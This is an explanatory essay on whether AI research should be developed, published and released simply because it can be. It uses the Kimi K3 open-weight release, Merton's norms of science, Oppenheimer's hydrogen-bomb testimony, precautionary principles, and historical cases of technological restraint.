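# Whether AI should be built and shared because it can be: restraint in developing, publishing and releasing AI research

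## What is shared when AI research is shared

Restraint in AI research means choosing to delay, limit or forgo developing, publishing or releasing a technology when one could do so. People argue for restraint because much AI work is dual-use, meaning that it can be used for both benefit and serious harm. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the evidence by more than 100 experts, points out that the same features can help both medical research and someone who means harm. Critics of restraint cite what openness has done for science and doubt that one laboratory's caution changes much while others carry on.

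Most current AI systems are built around a model, a program that developers train instead of writing out rule by rule. Training means running the program on large amounts of data and repeatedly adjusting the numbers inside it, called weights, until its outputs improve. Anyone who has the weights and enough computing power can run the model and alter it. A general-purpose model handles many kinds of task, from drafting a contract to writing software, and a frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Leading models cost hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, according to Bengio and colleagues, and that cost strongly affects who can profit from what others share.

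### Four decisions

The question of whether to "go ahead" with an AI technology usually covers four separate decisions. The first is a team's decision to research something. The team or its employer then decides whether to publish, which means making a method, result or piece of code public. The third decision is whether to release a model, which means letting people outside the developer use it. The fourth is whether to use it, and the person who decides this is often a stranger to the developer.

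The Chinese company Moonshot AI sold access to its model Kimi K3 before releasing the weights, and it published only part of how the model was made. Moonshot unveiled K3 on July 17, 2026 and sold subscriptions to it, according to *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* (Krywko, 2026). *Moonshot AI opens Kimi K3 weights, challenging US closed-model economics* (Chang, 2026) reported that the company posted the weights for anyone to download on July 27. Moonshot described the model's design in some detail, but the K3 page of the chipmaker NVIDIA lists the size of the training data and the way Moonshot collected it as "undisclosed". A company can also publish a paper about a model without releasing the model. Google did this with Flamingo, which Bengio and colleagues give as an example of a fully closed model, one that outsiders cannot use at all. Laboratories also keep some models entirely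 to themselves.

Developing, publishing and releasing AI research are separate decisions, and a reason for one is seldom a reason for the next. A team may have good reason to study how a model could help someone break into computer systems, since defenders need to know, but no reason to release the model that does it best. But the decisions affect one another. Researchers who have spent a year on a method want credit for it, which encourages them to publish, and a developer that posts a model's weights lets everyone who downloads them decide how to use them.

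### Five forms of sharing

Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, placed the ways of releasing an AI system on a six-level scale from fully closed to fully open. The levels in between include staged release (opening a model in steps, with time to watch for harm), access over the internet, and download. The scale covers finished systems, but research is also shared as ideas, papers and code, and the recipient needs different things to use each one.

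Imagine a laboratory whose researchers notice that a model learns long office tasks faster if, after each round of training, they send it back to the tasks it almost finished and drop the ones it found easy or hopeless. They call this near-miss training, and it halves their training bill. (Laboratory, method and saving are all invented.)

The laboratory begins by selling the use of a model that it has trained this way. Under this arrangement, called hosted access, the model stays on the computers of its developer or of a cloud provider. Customers reach it through a website or a programming interface, which lets their own software send it requests. They need an account and perhaps some money. They can ask questions and set tasks, and some developers let them adapt the model to a special purpose, without holding the weights. Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues (2025) observe in *Beyond Release*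 that the developer bears the cost of storage and hosting, and that an easy interface brings in people without technical training, including malicious ones. Customers do not see the method itself. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) defines a closed model as a hidden procedure, which may combine several models with further processing before and after.

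Structured access is hosted access in which the developer decides who may use which capabilities, and can withdraw them. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) credits the term to the researcher Toby Shevlane and says this arrangement lets a developer enforce rules of use, monitor use and revoke access. Krywko reports that Moonshot stopped taking new subscribers to K3 within three days of its launch, though it did so because demand had exceeded its computing power. No developer can take back the answers that customers already have, and customers may use those answers to train their own models, which is called distillation.

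Then one of the researchers tells a friend at a rival company over dinner that the trick is to train on near misses. How useful the idea is depends on the friend's employer. Someone there has to work out how near a miss must be, collect suitable tasks, write the software and pay for the training, which is very expensive at the frontier. The idea is therefore worth little to a hobbyist and a good deal to a company with a data centre. Peer reviewers also learn ideas before they are published and can't be made to forget them, so NeurIPS (2026), one of the field's main conferences, forbids its reviewers to use ideas, code or results from the papers they read until the work is public and the authors have given permission.

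With part of the secret already known, the laboratory publishes a paper. Readers get the thresholds, the order of the steps, the measurements and perhaps the variants that failed. These details spare them months of trial and error and let them check the claim or improve on it, though they still need programmers, data and computing power. The laboratory can take the paper back only for a short while. AI researchers post much of their work on arXiv, a free server for preprints, which are papers made public before or without journal review. According to its help page *Withdrawing an article*, an author may delete a submission only until the server announces it. A later withdrawal adds a new version with a notice and a reason, but the full text of the old version stays open to anyone.

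Sharing the code as well removes much of the remaining need for skill. NeurIPS asks that a code submission include the training and evaluation programs, list the other software they depend on, and ideally run without changes. With such code for near-miss training, a competent student can start a training run without quite understanding why it works. The student also needs data, which may be easy to get. Solaiman and colleagues describe the Pile, a public training collection of 1,346 gigabytes, as relatively accessible to host. The student needs computing power too, and the code will hardly run if it depends on libraries only the laboratory has. The laboratory cannot delete copies of the code that other people have saved.

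Last, the laboratory posts the weights, which gives the results of near-miss training to people who could never have afforded to apply it. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone may download. Most such releases are not properly "open source" because, as Bengio and colleagues note, they leave out the training code and the data. A person with the weights can run the model without training it, study it, adapt it with far less data and computing power than the original training took, and remove its safeguards, all without being monitored.

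K3 gives a sense of how much a developer can hand over in this way. *Kimi K3*, Moonshot's own description of the model, compares it with leading closed models of July 2026. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of work in a computer terminal, K3 scored 88.3, against 88.0 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and 88.8 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. On Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge, K3 scored 43.5 and Fable 5 scored 53.3, both without tools. Open-weight models generally lag behind closed ones. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, cites a July estimate by the UK government's AI Security Institute that the leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind the best closed models in cyber capabilities. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3 License* (2026) gives permission, free of charge, to anyone who obtains a copy.

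The recipient's remaining expense is hardware, and the amount varies greatly with the size of the model. K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters (in practice, its weights), and the files take up about 1.56 terabytes. The chipmaker AMD ran them on eight of its data-centre chips. The deployment report *Kimi-K3 on 16× H200 141GB* describes an outside user running them on sixteen Nvidia chips in two machines. Solaiman and colleagues give an early-2025 price of about $32,000 a chip, so sixteen would cost roughly half a million dollars before servers and electricity. Most individuals can't afford that, but it is very little compared with the cost of developing such a model. Smaller models need much less hardware. *Measuring the Inference Energy Efficiency of Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) lists Qwen3.6-27B, from the Chinese company Alibaba, at 51.8 gibibytes, or 28.8 in a lower-precision version. Either version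 fits on a single data-centre chip, and some open-weight models run on a personal device.

In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) infer from these costs that the danger of misuse of the largest open-weight models comes mainly from well-resourced actors. They wrote the framework at the Chinese organisations Concordia AI and Z.AI, and Z.AI has a stake in the answer because it releases open-weight models. The inference is sound but incomplete, because people who cannot buy the chips can rent them by the hour or use a copy of the model hosted by another company, on that company's terms.

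Nobody can undo the release of a model's weights. Sites that host models, such as Hugging Face, can take one down, which Bengio and colleagues think is a significant barrier to many casual misusers, but anyone who has kept a copy can post it elsewhere. Flaws are also harder to fix after release. A host can fix a flaw for all its customers at once, but people who have downloaded the weights get the fix only if they choose to install it. Tse and colleagues stress that a developer can open a closed model later but cannot close an open one. Waiting therefore leaves both choices available. This supports delaying release more strongly than refusing it outright, since people go without the benefits of the open model for as long as the developer waits.

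Releasing the weights does not share near-miss training, at least not directly. Someone who downloads them gets a finished model without the method used to train it, and the model becomes outdated. TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reported that Moonshot had already posted the weights of a newer model by November 2026. Rivals can apply a published method to every model they train from then on. A paper may therefore give away more in the long run than a model does, even if most of its readers cannot use it when it is published.

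### Where the norm of openness comes from

AI researchers routinely take several of these steps, and the habit is older than their field. The American sociologist Robert Merton explained the reasoning behind it during the Second World War, when he believed science was under attack and had to account for itself. His paper *The Normative Structure of Science* (1942) described four norms that scientists hold themselves to, including one he called "communism" (the quotation marks are his). Under this norm, findings come from collaboration and belong to the community, and the discoverer is entitled only to recognition and esteem. Since recognition depends on publication, scientists have both a duty and a personal incentive to publish. Secrecy is the opposite of the norm, and scientists condemn the suppression of a discovery even when there is no ulterior motive. Merton's example was the physicist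 Henry Cavendish, who failed to communicate important results and whom the novelist Aldous Huxley thought "selfish and anti-social".

Merton was reporting a moral consensus, and a consensus can be wrong. In a footnote he added later, he remarked that Hiroshima had forced many more scientists to see what their research could do to society. The norm also concerns findings, and a set of weights is closer to a finished machine than to a finding. A duty to report findings therefore does not by itself imply a duty to release weights.

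AI researchers put this ideal into practice by sharing preprints, code and data. Free preprints let anyone read a paper, and they also help researchers get credit. The arXiv help page *Submission Version Availability* mentions that keeping old versions public helps to establish who had an idea first. In *The tension between openness and prudence in responsible AI research*, Whittlestone and Ovadya describe the backlash among AI researchers when the journal *Nature Machine Intelligence* chose closed access, and the push by leading conferences for authors to release code and data. NeurIPS encourages authors to release code but doesn't require it. Its earlier guidelines "strongly encouraged" authors to submit code for experimental results. In its 2026 handbook, NeurIPS still encourages this and asks for public links once a paper is accepted. It also asks for enough information for others to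 reproduce the results, though authors may provide a description instead of the code. NeurIPS now combines this openness with caution by telling authors, in the same handbook, to put safeguards on models with a high risk of misuse.

Whittlestone and Ovadya traced disagreement about the norm to differing beliefs about how much harm misuse would do compared with secrecy, whether holding research back would prevent that harm, and how soon more dangerous systems would arrive.

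### Three questions

The question underlying those disagreements is whether a laboratory's ability to build a frontier model is a reason to build it. The technological imperative is the doctrine that people ought to do, must do or will do whatever is technically possible, and much AI work goes ahead as if it were true.

If being able to build and share AI does not settle whether to do so, researchers and developers have to decide when to limit sharing. Openness lets outsiders check and improve a model, but it also lets them misuse it. Of the five forms of sharing, only hosted access gives developers much ability to restrict or withdraw what they have shared.

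Limits also may not hold across borders. Anyone with an internet connection can download a file that Moonshot posts in China, and a government can forbid its own laboratories to publish but not laboratories elsewhere.

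## Why "it can be built" does not show "it should be built"

In the 1960s Hasan Ozbekhan, a theorist of planning, summed up the technological imperative as "can" implies "ought". The phrase is the subtitle of his essay *The Triumph of Technology*, which appeared in *Planning for diversity and choice*, a collection of conference papers edited by Anderson (1968). Most philosophers accept the converse, that "ought" implies "can", because nobody has a duty to do the impossible, but Ozbekhan's version does not follow from it. He was describing a civilization that regards technology as triumphant. He advised planners to decide first what they value and then to judge what is feasible in that light.

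An Aberystwyth University page on technological determinism, which credits Ozbekhan, distinguishes three readings of the doctrine, "ought", "must" and "will". A company director who tells the board "we have to build the next model" could mean that the model would do good, that the company will fail without it, or that a rival will build it next year. The director would need a moral argument to support the first claim, the company's accounts to support the second, and some knowledge of the rival to support the third.

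A claim of practical necessity always depends on an aim. The French anthropologist and politician Jacques Soustelle argued that the atomic bomb had been necessary simply because people could make it, but he did not say what it was necessary for. The director's company must build the model to survive, but whether its survival justifies the risk to other people is again a moral question. Sometimes "must" only means that stopping would be very expensive. The Aberystwyth page gives the example of nuclear power, which a country can abandon if it has the political will, though the cost may seem prohibitive.

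Some evidence supports the prediction, since inventors in different places have often hit on the same thing at about the same time. The mathematician John von Neumann worried that people find technological possibilities "irresistible". But the Aberystwyth page quotes the writer Michael Shallis on the countless inventions that nobody wanted and that faded away. Even if someone will build a particular AI system anyway, it doesn't follow that anyone should, just as the police's ability to predict next year's burglaries fairly well doesn't justify committing them.

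### Oppenheimer and the "technically sweet" bomb

The physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the laboratory that built the first atomic bomb, gave the best-known statement of the doctrine in 1954. At a US government hearing on whether to trust him with secrets, his questioners asked why he had opposed the hydrogen bomb in 1949. The historian Polenberg (2002) edited the transcript as *In the Matter of J. Robert Oppenheimer*.

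In 1949 Oppenheimer chaired the General Advisory Committee, a group of scientists, including some of the best physicists alive, who advised the Atomic Energy Commission. The committee thought that a concerted effort had a "better than even chance" of producing the hydrogen bomb, but still advised against an all-out programme. Two members, Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi, wrote that the bomb was "necessarily an evil thing considered in any light". Oppenheimer and others signed a milder statement, hoping that the United States could set an example by holding back. Oppenheimer testified that the members had objected because they disliked the weapon, not because they thought it impossible to make.

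In June 1951 the physicist Edward Teller brought an improved design to a meeting at Princeton. Gordon Dean, then the commission's chairman, testified that everyone at the table was enthusiastic, and that within four days he had committed the commission to a new plant without money for it in the budget. The United States tested the device in November 1952. Oppenheimer called the 1949 programme "a tortured thing" and the 1951 programme "technically so sweet that you could not argue about that". He said more generally that "when you see something that is technically sweet ...", and that people argue about what to do with it only after the technical success. By his account, the committee's later reports did not mention the moral and political issues.

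This is a believable description of how scientists behave, and Oppenheimer partly meant it as one. It is a poor justification, because an elegant design makes a bomb easier to build without making it better to have. But elsewhere in the testimony he gave another reason. He said that if the committee had known in 1949 what it learned later, it would have concluded that keeping the weapon out of enemy hands was almost hopeless, and it should then have recommended going "full steam" ahead. On this account, the new design mattered as evidence of what the Soviet Union could do. That is a serious argument, but it rests on a claim about a rival, which others can check and dispute.

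### The missing premise

The moral version of the technological imperative, written out in full, is a short argument:

- We can build this.
- We ought to build whatever we can build.
- So we ought to build this.

Going from "it can be built" to "it should be built" requires the premise that whatever can be built should be built. People seldom state this premise, and it cannot be true. Suppose a laboratory has enough computing power to train either of two large models, but not both. The premise implies that the laboratory should train both, which is impossible. It also implies that every country with a good chemical industry should make nerve gas.

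The Catholic Church has rejected even the weaker inference from "it can be done" to "it may be done". The Congregation for the Doctrine of the Faith's *Instruction on Respect for Human Life in Its Origin* (1987), usually called *Donum Vitae*, deals with embryo research and artificial procreation and holds that "what is technically possible is not for that very reason morally admissible". If feasibility does not show that an act is permitted, it does not show that anyone has a duty to perform it. This step requires no religious belief, although the Church's verdicts on particular techniques rest on its teaching about human life. Pope Leo XIV devoted his first encyclical, *Magnifica Humanitas* (May 2026), to protecting the human person in the age of AI.

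Bunge's *Towards a Technoethics* explains why technical knowledge alone cannot settle what to do. Suppose that doing M brings about a goal G and a side effect S. An engineer can derive two opposite rules from this law: to get G and S, do M; to avoid G and S, refrain from M. The engineer can choose between them only by deciding what G and S are worth. For example, if a laboratory posts a model's weights, small companies may be able to build products on it and fraudsters may be able to write better lies. Someone who knows this still has to weigh the products against the lies. Bunge thought that psychology and control theory had broken down the strict separation between facts and values, but he still required the valuation to be explicit. He warned that without it, people underrate side effects and may confuse means with ends.

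Few people would defend the middle line of the argument as stated. They usually mean something more reasonable about technology in general, knowledge or the freedom to inquire.

### New technology is good on average

Many people believe that new technology usually does more good than harm, and that this is reason enough to go ahead. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philosophy of Technology* traces this hopeful view to Francis Bacon's *New Atlantis* (1627) and says it was dominant well into the nineteenth century. It notes that even Karl Marx did not blame the steam engine for the vices of its owners. Vaccines and electric light are strong evidence for the hopeful view, and many useful inventions alarmed people when they were new.

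An average, however, is weak evidence about a particular case. Imagine a hundred technologies, of which ninety-nine bring a benefit of 10 each and one causes a loss of 500. Together they are worth 490, an average of 4.9 each, but a society that could recognize the harmful one in advance and chose not to build it would gain 990. The historical average also includes the effects of past caution. Engineers abandoned some designs and regulators refused others, so the record does not show what would have happened if people had built everything they could.

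An optimist may answer that nobody can tell in advance which technologies will be harmful. MIT Technology Review's *Not By Reason Alone* (2000) made this argument against calls to halt research on intelligent machines, and called it arrogant to think that human logic can anticipate the effects of what people do. The argument has some force, since forecasts about technology are often bad. But if people cannot foresee the harms of a particular system, they can hardly foresee its benefits either, so the optimist has no special reason to build it. The optimist is left with a modest presumption in favour of new technology, which evidence about a given system can overturn.

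### Knowledge is neutral and only its use can be wrong

On this view a discovery is morally neutral, and whoever misuses it is to blame for any harm. Bunge accepted this for pure science, which he considered good or at worst indifferent because it only improves our understanding of the world. The view is appealing because a chemist who works out how a poison acts on nerves helps the doctor who treats poisoning as well as the poisoner, and it would be strange to hold the chemist guilty of every murder that follows.

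Bunge did not extend this to technology, which gives people power over things and over other people. He cited the design of extermination camps as technology that is evil by any moral code except a mass murderer's. He also held technologists responsible to their employers and to everyone else their work affects. *Donum Vitae* goes further and calls it "illusory" to claim that even scientific research is morally neutral. But even if research is neutral, training a frontier AI model is an act with foreseeable results, so an argument about the innocence of knowledge does not cover it.

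Gordon Gray, who chaired the panel at Oppenheimer's hearing, asked him whether he distinguished sharply between developing a weapon and committing oneself to use it. Oppenheimer replied that there was a sharp distinction, "but in fact we have not made it". He said his moral objections to the hydrogen bomb began when he saw that the United States would tend to use any weapon it had. Likewise, a developer who can predict how others will use a model has to count that use among the consequences of building it, even if the users are also to blame. But the developer is less to blame when misuse is harder to predict, and it would be unreasonable to expect a researcher to foresee every application of a general method.

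### Inquiry must be free

Oppenheimer once defended the bomb project by appealing to the scientist's calling. Today in Science History quotes him as saying that the work was "an organic necessity" and that a scientist believes "it is good to find out how the world works". He added that a scientist believes in giving mankind the greatest possible power to control the world. He moved from discovering things to handing over power in a single sentence, although these are different acts.

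Free inquiry has a better defence than "it can be built". Nobody knows beforehand which research will matter. Scientists find one another's mistakes by arguing in the open, and officials with the power to forbid research may use it to protect themselves. Max More, a founder of the transhumanist Extropy Institute, wrote *Embrace, Don’t Relinquish, the Future* in reply to a call for limits. He placed the call's author in a "centuries-old procession of theocrats, autocrats, and technocrats" who had attacked the pursuit of knowledge.

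The history is a good reason to distrust censors. But a right to inquire protects researchers from interference, and having a right to do something is not a reason to do it. A laboratory that decides on its own not to train a model has violated nobody's freedom. Researchers also accept limits on how they inquire. A doctor who wants to test a drug on people, for example, needs their consent, however interesting the result would be. And much of the work of building and selling an AI model is not inquiry in the relevant sense. The argument from free inquiry is therefore strongest against a government that wants to forbid a paper, and much weaker when the decision is whether to post a set of weights.

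### Danger does not settle the matter either

The opposite inference, that nobody should build a technology because it is dangerous, is just as common. It also lacks a premise, since people build and use many dangerous things for good reasons. Samuel Butler's novel *Erewhon* (1872), which the Stanford Encyclopedia treats as a turning point in attitudes to technology, imagines a country that fully accepted this inference. Its people feared that machines would keep improving until they replaced humankind, so they banned all machines and made owning one a capital crime.

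In "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us" (Wired, 2000), Bill Joy, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems, argued that genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics differ from earlier dangers because their products may be able to copy themselves. These technologies also have commercial uses, so companies will develop them outside the military laboratories that kept nuclear research under some control. Joy rejected defensive shields and escape into space as solutions. He concluded that the only realistic choice was to relinquish the most dangerous technologies "by limiting our pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge". He granted that knowledge is good and that open access to it is a bedrock value of society, one that people should re-examine only if it put them in clear danger of extinction.

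Joy's essay said that the breakthrough leading to molecular "assemblers", tiny machines able to make almost any product, was quite likely within 20 years, but 2020 passed without one. The philosopher Hans Jonas defended prophets whose warnings do not come true. Claremont Review of Books' *Technology Philosophy and Faith* quotes him: "The prophecy of doom is made to avert its coming". If people heed a warning, the disaster does not happen and the prophet looks foolish. That defence does not help Joy much, because governments and companies went on funding nanotechnology and the assemblers still failed to appear. If the world had followed his advice, it would have accepted all the drawbacks of relinquishment to prevent something that was not about to happen.

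The harm from not building something is easy to overlook. Joy himself gave the example of golden rice, a crop engineered to contain vitamin A, which he thought was probably a good thing if its developers took proper care. A lack of vitamin A can blind or kill young children, so a country that refuses the crop because it considers genetic engineering dangerous may also have victims, but they will not appear in any accident report. People almost never blame someone for failing to make a useful product the way they tend to blame the maker of a harmful one.

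Jonas offered the most developed argument for giving danger priority. He wrote in *Technology and Responsibility* (1980) that modern technology has produced actions so new in scale and consequences "that the framework of former ethics can no longer contain them". Older rules of justice and honesty still govern how people treat their neighbours, but they offer less guidance when millions of people act together and the effects fall on people far away or not yet born. Jonas therefore proposed a new imperative, which transnational.live's *The Imperative of Responsibility* (2023) describes as a reworking of Kant's: the effects of our actions must be "compatible with the permanence of genuine human life".

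In *The Imperative of Responsibility* Jonas also argued that when the stakes are this high, people should give more weight to the bad prognosis than to the good one. He treated large technological projects as wagers. A person may gamble with their own money, and a statesman may gamble with the lives of a nation in an emergency, but nobody may stake the existence of humanity for the sake of improvement. The loss would be total, and its victims would include people who had no part in the bet.

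This is persuasive as a rule for extreme cases. It does not support a general rule against dangerous technology, because most dangers, including most misuse of AI, do not threaten humanity's existence. It also gives no clear answer when both building a system and not building it could end badly. One person may fear that an AI system will help create a pandemic, while another fears a natural pandemic that the system could have helped stop. Preferring the gloomier forecast does not settle the choice unless one can say which outcome is more likely and which is worse.

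People who roughly agree about the danger can also disagree about what to do. Joy reported that the inventor Ray Kurzweil gave humanity only "a better than even chance of making it through". But Kurzweil (2000), in *Promise and Peril*, rejected relinquishment and called for ethical guidelines and responsible oversight, partly because he thought the developments were inevitable.

### The burden of proof

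When nobody knows how dangerous a technology is, much depends on who has to prove the case. Precautionary principles favour caution until more is known. Under the mild version in the Rio Declaration, which governments adopted at a United Nations conference in 1992, governments should not use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against threats of serious or irreversible damage. Stronger versions require anyone who wants to introduce a technology to show first that it is safe.

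Permissive principles place the burden of proof on those who want to restrict a technology. Max More later named this position the "proactionary principle" and asked that decision-makers weigh the harms of restriction as carefully as the harms of the technology. Its supporters point out that nobody can prove a new thing will never do harm, so a strict demand for proof of safety amounts to a ban. They add that a ban also has uncertain effects, so nobody could justify it either if every action had to be proved safe in advance.

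Defenders of precaution reply that the developer has the model, the test results and the money to run more tests, while the people who might be harmed have none of these. If critics must prove harm before anyone acts, the developer also gains by not looking for it. Bunge held that the affected community has a right to keep large projects under the control of independent specialists, and to veto a project whose harms are likely to outweigh its benefits.

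Neither a permissive rule nor a precautionary one works well for all of AI. A permissive rule suits a small experiment that researchers can stop if it goes wrong, since they will learn more by trying it than by arguing about it. A precautionary rule suits the release of a highly capable model's weights, because nobody can undo it. It seems fair to expect the developer to provide good evidence of what the model can do and how much harm is likely. The developer should not have to provide certainty, since that requirement would amount to the ban that critics fear.

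### Building now, later or never

A calculation with invented numbers shows why knowing that a technology can be built does not settle whether it should be. In this example, the technology will bring benefits worth 100 a year for the next 20 years, after which something better will replace it. Building it carries a 5% chance of an accident that causes 100,000 in harm. The expected value is the sum of each possible outcome multiplied by its probability.

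The benefits of building now come to 20 × 100, or 2,000. The expected loss is 5% of 100,000, or 5,000, so building now is worth −3,000. If two years of testing would cut the chance of the accident to 1%, the developer would lose two years of benefits, leaving 1,800, and the expected loss would fall to 1,000. Waiting would then be worth +800, while never building would be worth 0.

The developer could also build at once with stricter safeguards. Suppose these lower the yearly benefit by 30, to 70, but reduce the risk to 1% from the start. The benefit over 20 years is then 1,400, and subtracting the expected loss of 1,000 leaves a value of +400.

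| Choice | Benefits | Expected loss | Expected value |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Build now | 2,000 | 5,000 | −3,000 |
| Build now with safeguards | 1,400 | 1,000 | +400 |
| Wait two years, then build | 1,800 | 1,000 | +800 |
| Never build | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The technology is equally feasible in every row of the table. Someone who argues "we can, so we should" would choose the worst option, and someone who argues "it is dangerous, so we should not" would give up a gain of 800. Both consider only whether to go ahead and overlook when and on what terms.

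Waiting is not always best. If the chance of an accident were only 0.1%, building now would be worth 1,900, and waiting would be worth at most 1,800 even if it removed the risk completely. Waiting also helps only if someone uses the time to reduce the risk. If the developer shelves the project for two years and learns nothing, the risk stays at 5% and the value drops to −3,200, so it would be better never to build. A long delay can also cancel the gain. If the testing took ten years instead of two, the remaining benefits would be 1,000 and the expected loss 1,000, which is no better than never building.

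The distinction between "not now" and "never" also came up at Oppenheimer's hearing. In its main report, the committee had called it wrong "at the present moment" to commit to an all-out effort to build the super bomb. Time's *The Oppenheimer Case* quotes the government's lawyer, Roger Robb, asking whether the annex that Oppenheimer signed had stated that the bomb "should never be produced". Oppenheimer agreed that it had, and that the annex opposed the programme itself, not just a crash programme. A reason to reject a rushed project is not necessarily a reason to reject the weapon forever, and the committee had put forward both positions.

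The weak point of any such calculation is the probability. In the example, building now breaks even when the chance of an accident is 2%. An expert who puts the chance at 0.5% will report an expected value of +1,500, and one who puts it at 5% will report −3,000. For a technology that nobody has used before, there may be no data to show which estimate is closer to the truth. The decision then often depends on who has the burden of proof.

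### Consent and the distribution of risk

Even with perfect probabilities, the total would not show who gains and who loses. Suppose that the developer in the example receives all the benefits but would bear only a tenth of the harm from an accident, with the rest falling on strangers. For the developer, building now is worth 2,000 minus 500, or +1,500, so the developer goes ahead and everyone together is worse off by 3,000. Making developers pay for all the harm they cause would correct this for moderate losses, but it cannot work for the largest ones. Joy's Wired essay cites David Forrest's observation that no developer could cover the cost of destroying the biosphere, which leaves only regulation.

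Bunge described the same conflict inside an ordinary engineering project. Managers want profit, workers want decent conditions, neighbours want clean air and customers want cheap and useful goods. An engineer who simply maximizes profit has already ranked these people, even if the engineer doesn't see this as a moral decision. Adding up everyone's gains and losses avoids that bias, but it also ranks people's interests, because a large enough benefit to some can always outweigh serious harm to a few. *Donum Vitae* rejects this trade-off when it refuses to take guidance from research's "possible usefulness to some at the expense of others".

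Consent is a separate matter from distribution. A climber and a bystander may face the same chance of being hit by a falling rock, but the climber chose it. Before the first atomic test in 1945, according to Joy, a revised calculation put the chance that the explosion would destroy the world at three in a million. Teller later said that he had been able to dismiss the possibility entirely. The world then had about 2.3 billion people, so a chance of three in a million amounts to roughly 7,000 expected deaths, far fewer than the war killed. Many people would object to the test even if they accepted that figure, because a few men in New Mexico were risking everyone's life without asking. The estimate of 7,000 also leaves out everyone who would have been born later, the people Jonas was most concerned about.

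Some moral views reject the calculation for certain acts. *Donum Vitae* holds that no aim can justify experiments on living human embryos that are not meant to treat the embryo itself. A reader may disagree about embryos and still accept that some acts, such as testing a poison on prisoners, are wrong whatever they would achieve. For someone who holds such a view, no benefit would make the act acceptable, so there is no point in estimating the benefit.

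Expected values can also mislead when people take the same kind of risk repeatedly. The choice to wait in the example has an expected value of +800 and a 1% chance of disaster. If fifty developers each make that choice, and their risks are independent, each has made a good bet by this measure, but the chance of at least one disaster is about 39%. This may be acceptable for ordinary accidents, since societies can absorb many losses, but later gains can't make up for a loss from which nobody recovers.

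It is unclear what consent to a frontier model would mean. When a town votes on a dam, the people who would be flooded can at least attend the meeting. But a widely shared model might harm people in every country, and no existing body can give or refuse permission on their behalf.

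## Whether restraint is possible: the argument that someone else will build it

Many developers accept that a technology is dangerous and go ahead anyway, because they expect someone else to build it if they don't. Written out, their reasoning runs as follows:

1. Someone will build this technology.
2. If I hold back, that will change neither whether it arrives nor when.
3. Whoever builds it in my place will be less careful, which would be worse.
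4. So I should build it.

Oppenheimer came close to the argument that someone else will build it in his "full steam" remark about the hydrogen bomb. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gave a current version in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He wrote that not building AI deprives humanity of its benefits or "simply places AI in the hands of authoritarian powers". This is a better argument than "we can, so we should" because evidence can support or undermine its claims about rivals.

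### Whether someone always builds it

The philosopher Nick Bostrom stated the general claim in *The Future of Humanity* (2009) and again in *Superintelligence* (2014). His "technological completion conjecture" is that if scientific and technological work does not effectively stop, people will eventually gain every important basic capability that some possible technology could give them.

The conjecture applies only if research does not permanently stop worldwide. It concerns broad capabilities, such as fast travel across oceans, rather than particular devices, and it does not predict when people will develop them. Bostrom granted that it could be false, either because some capability is too hard to reach or because people never get round to it. A company deciding whether to train a model next year needs a much stronger claim, that a rival will soon build roughly the same thing. Bostrom argued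 that restraint can still be useful even if every technology eventually arrives, because the order matters. People should therefore, in his view, slow down dangerous technologies and speed up the ones that protect against them.

History contains more restraint than most people expect. Matthijs Maas, a legal scholar who works on AI governance, collected examples in Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022), including some delays. People wove for about five thousand years before the flying shuttle, which carries the thread across the loom, came into use in 1733. Electric cars matched petrol cars' share of the American market in the 1900s, then lost it, partly because buyers thought petrol cars more masculine. Neural networks, the approach behind today's AI, may have lost decades because early funding and attention went to programs that manipulate symbols.

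In other cases, people dropped a technology altogether. By Maas's count, governments undertook or considered 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes and abandoned most of them. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union gave up radiological "death dust". Edward Teller, whose hydrogen bomb design had won over the doubters, also planned a weapon about 670,000 times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb, but nobody built it.

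The delays fit Bostrom's conjecture quite well, since flying shuttles, electric cars and neural networks all arrived in the end, but they undermine the idea that the timing is fixed. The abandoned projects are better evidence against the conjecture, though sometimes people got the same capability in another way. For instance, the United States gave up on nuclear-powered aircraft but got much of the range it had wanted from them through missiles and mid-air refuelling.

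The research group AI Impacts looked for cases in which the rewards of going ahead were very large. *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* summarizes three case studies by the group's researcher Jeffrey Heninger. They cover nuclear power, geoengineering (here, spreading particles in the upper atmosphere to reflect sunlight and cool the planet), and human challenge trials, in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine or treatment.

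| Technology | Value at stake | Who held it back | How |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geoengineering | $1–10 trillion a year in benefits, at a cost of $1–10 billion a year | Climate scientists and activist groups | They made the research taboo and opposed even small experiments |
| Nuclear power | In some countries, tens of billions of dollars and thousands of lives a year | Legislators and regulators, under public pressure | Italy banned it; US safety oversight raised construction costs tenfold |
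| Challenge trials for covid vaccines | More than a month's head start, many thousands of lives, and billions or trillions of dollars | Institutional review boards, which approve medical research | They enforced ethical norms against infecting volunteers |

In all three cases a fairly small number of people could block something of great value. AI Impacts points out that regulators have a reason to be strict, because the public blames them when something they approve goes wrong and gives them little credit when it goes well. Restraint can also perpetuate itself. Until about 1970, each doubling of nuclear capacity cut the cost per kilowatt by a constant fraction. Then opposition and regulation reduced the number of new plants, so builders learned more slowly how to make them cheap and safe, and the plants stayed expensive. Critics of geoengineering objected that nobody had shown it to be safe,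 but they also opposed the experiments that might have shown this.

But a taboo can end quickly. After the editor of a major climate journal broke the taboo on geoengineering, the number of papers on the subject grew more than twentyfold within two years. The restraint was also not always wise. AI Impacts considers public support for the current nuclear safety regime gravely mistaken, and people die when a vaccine is delayed.

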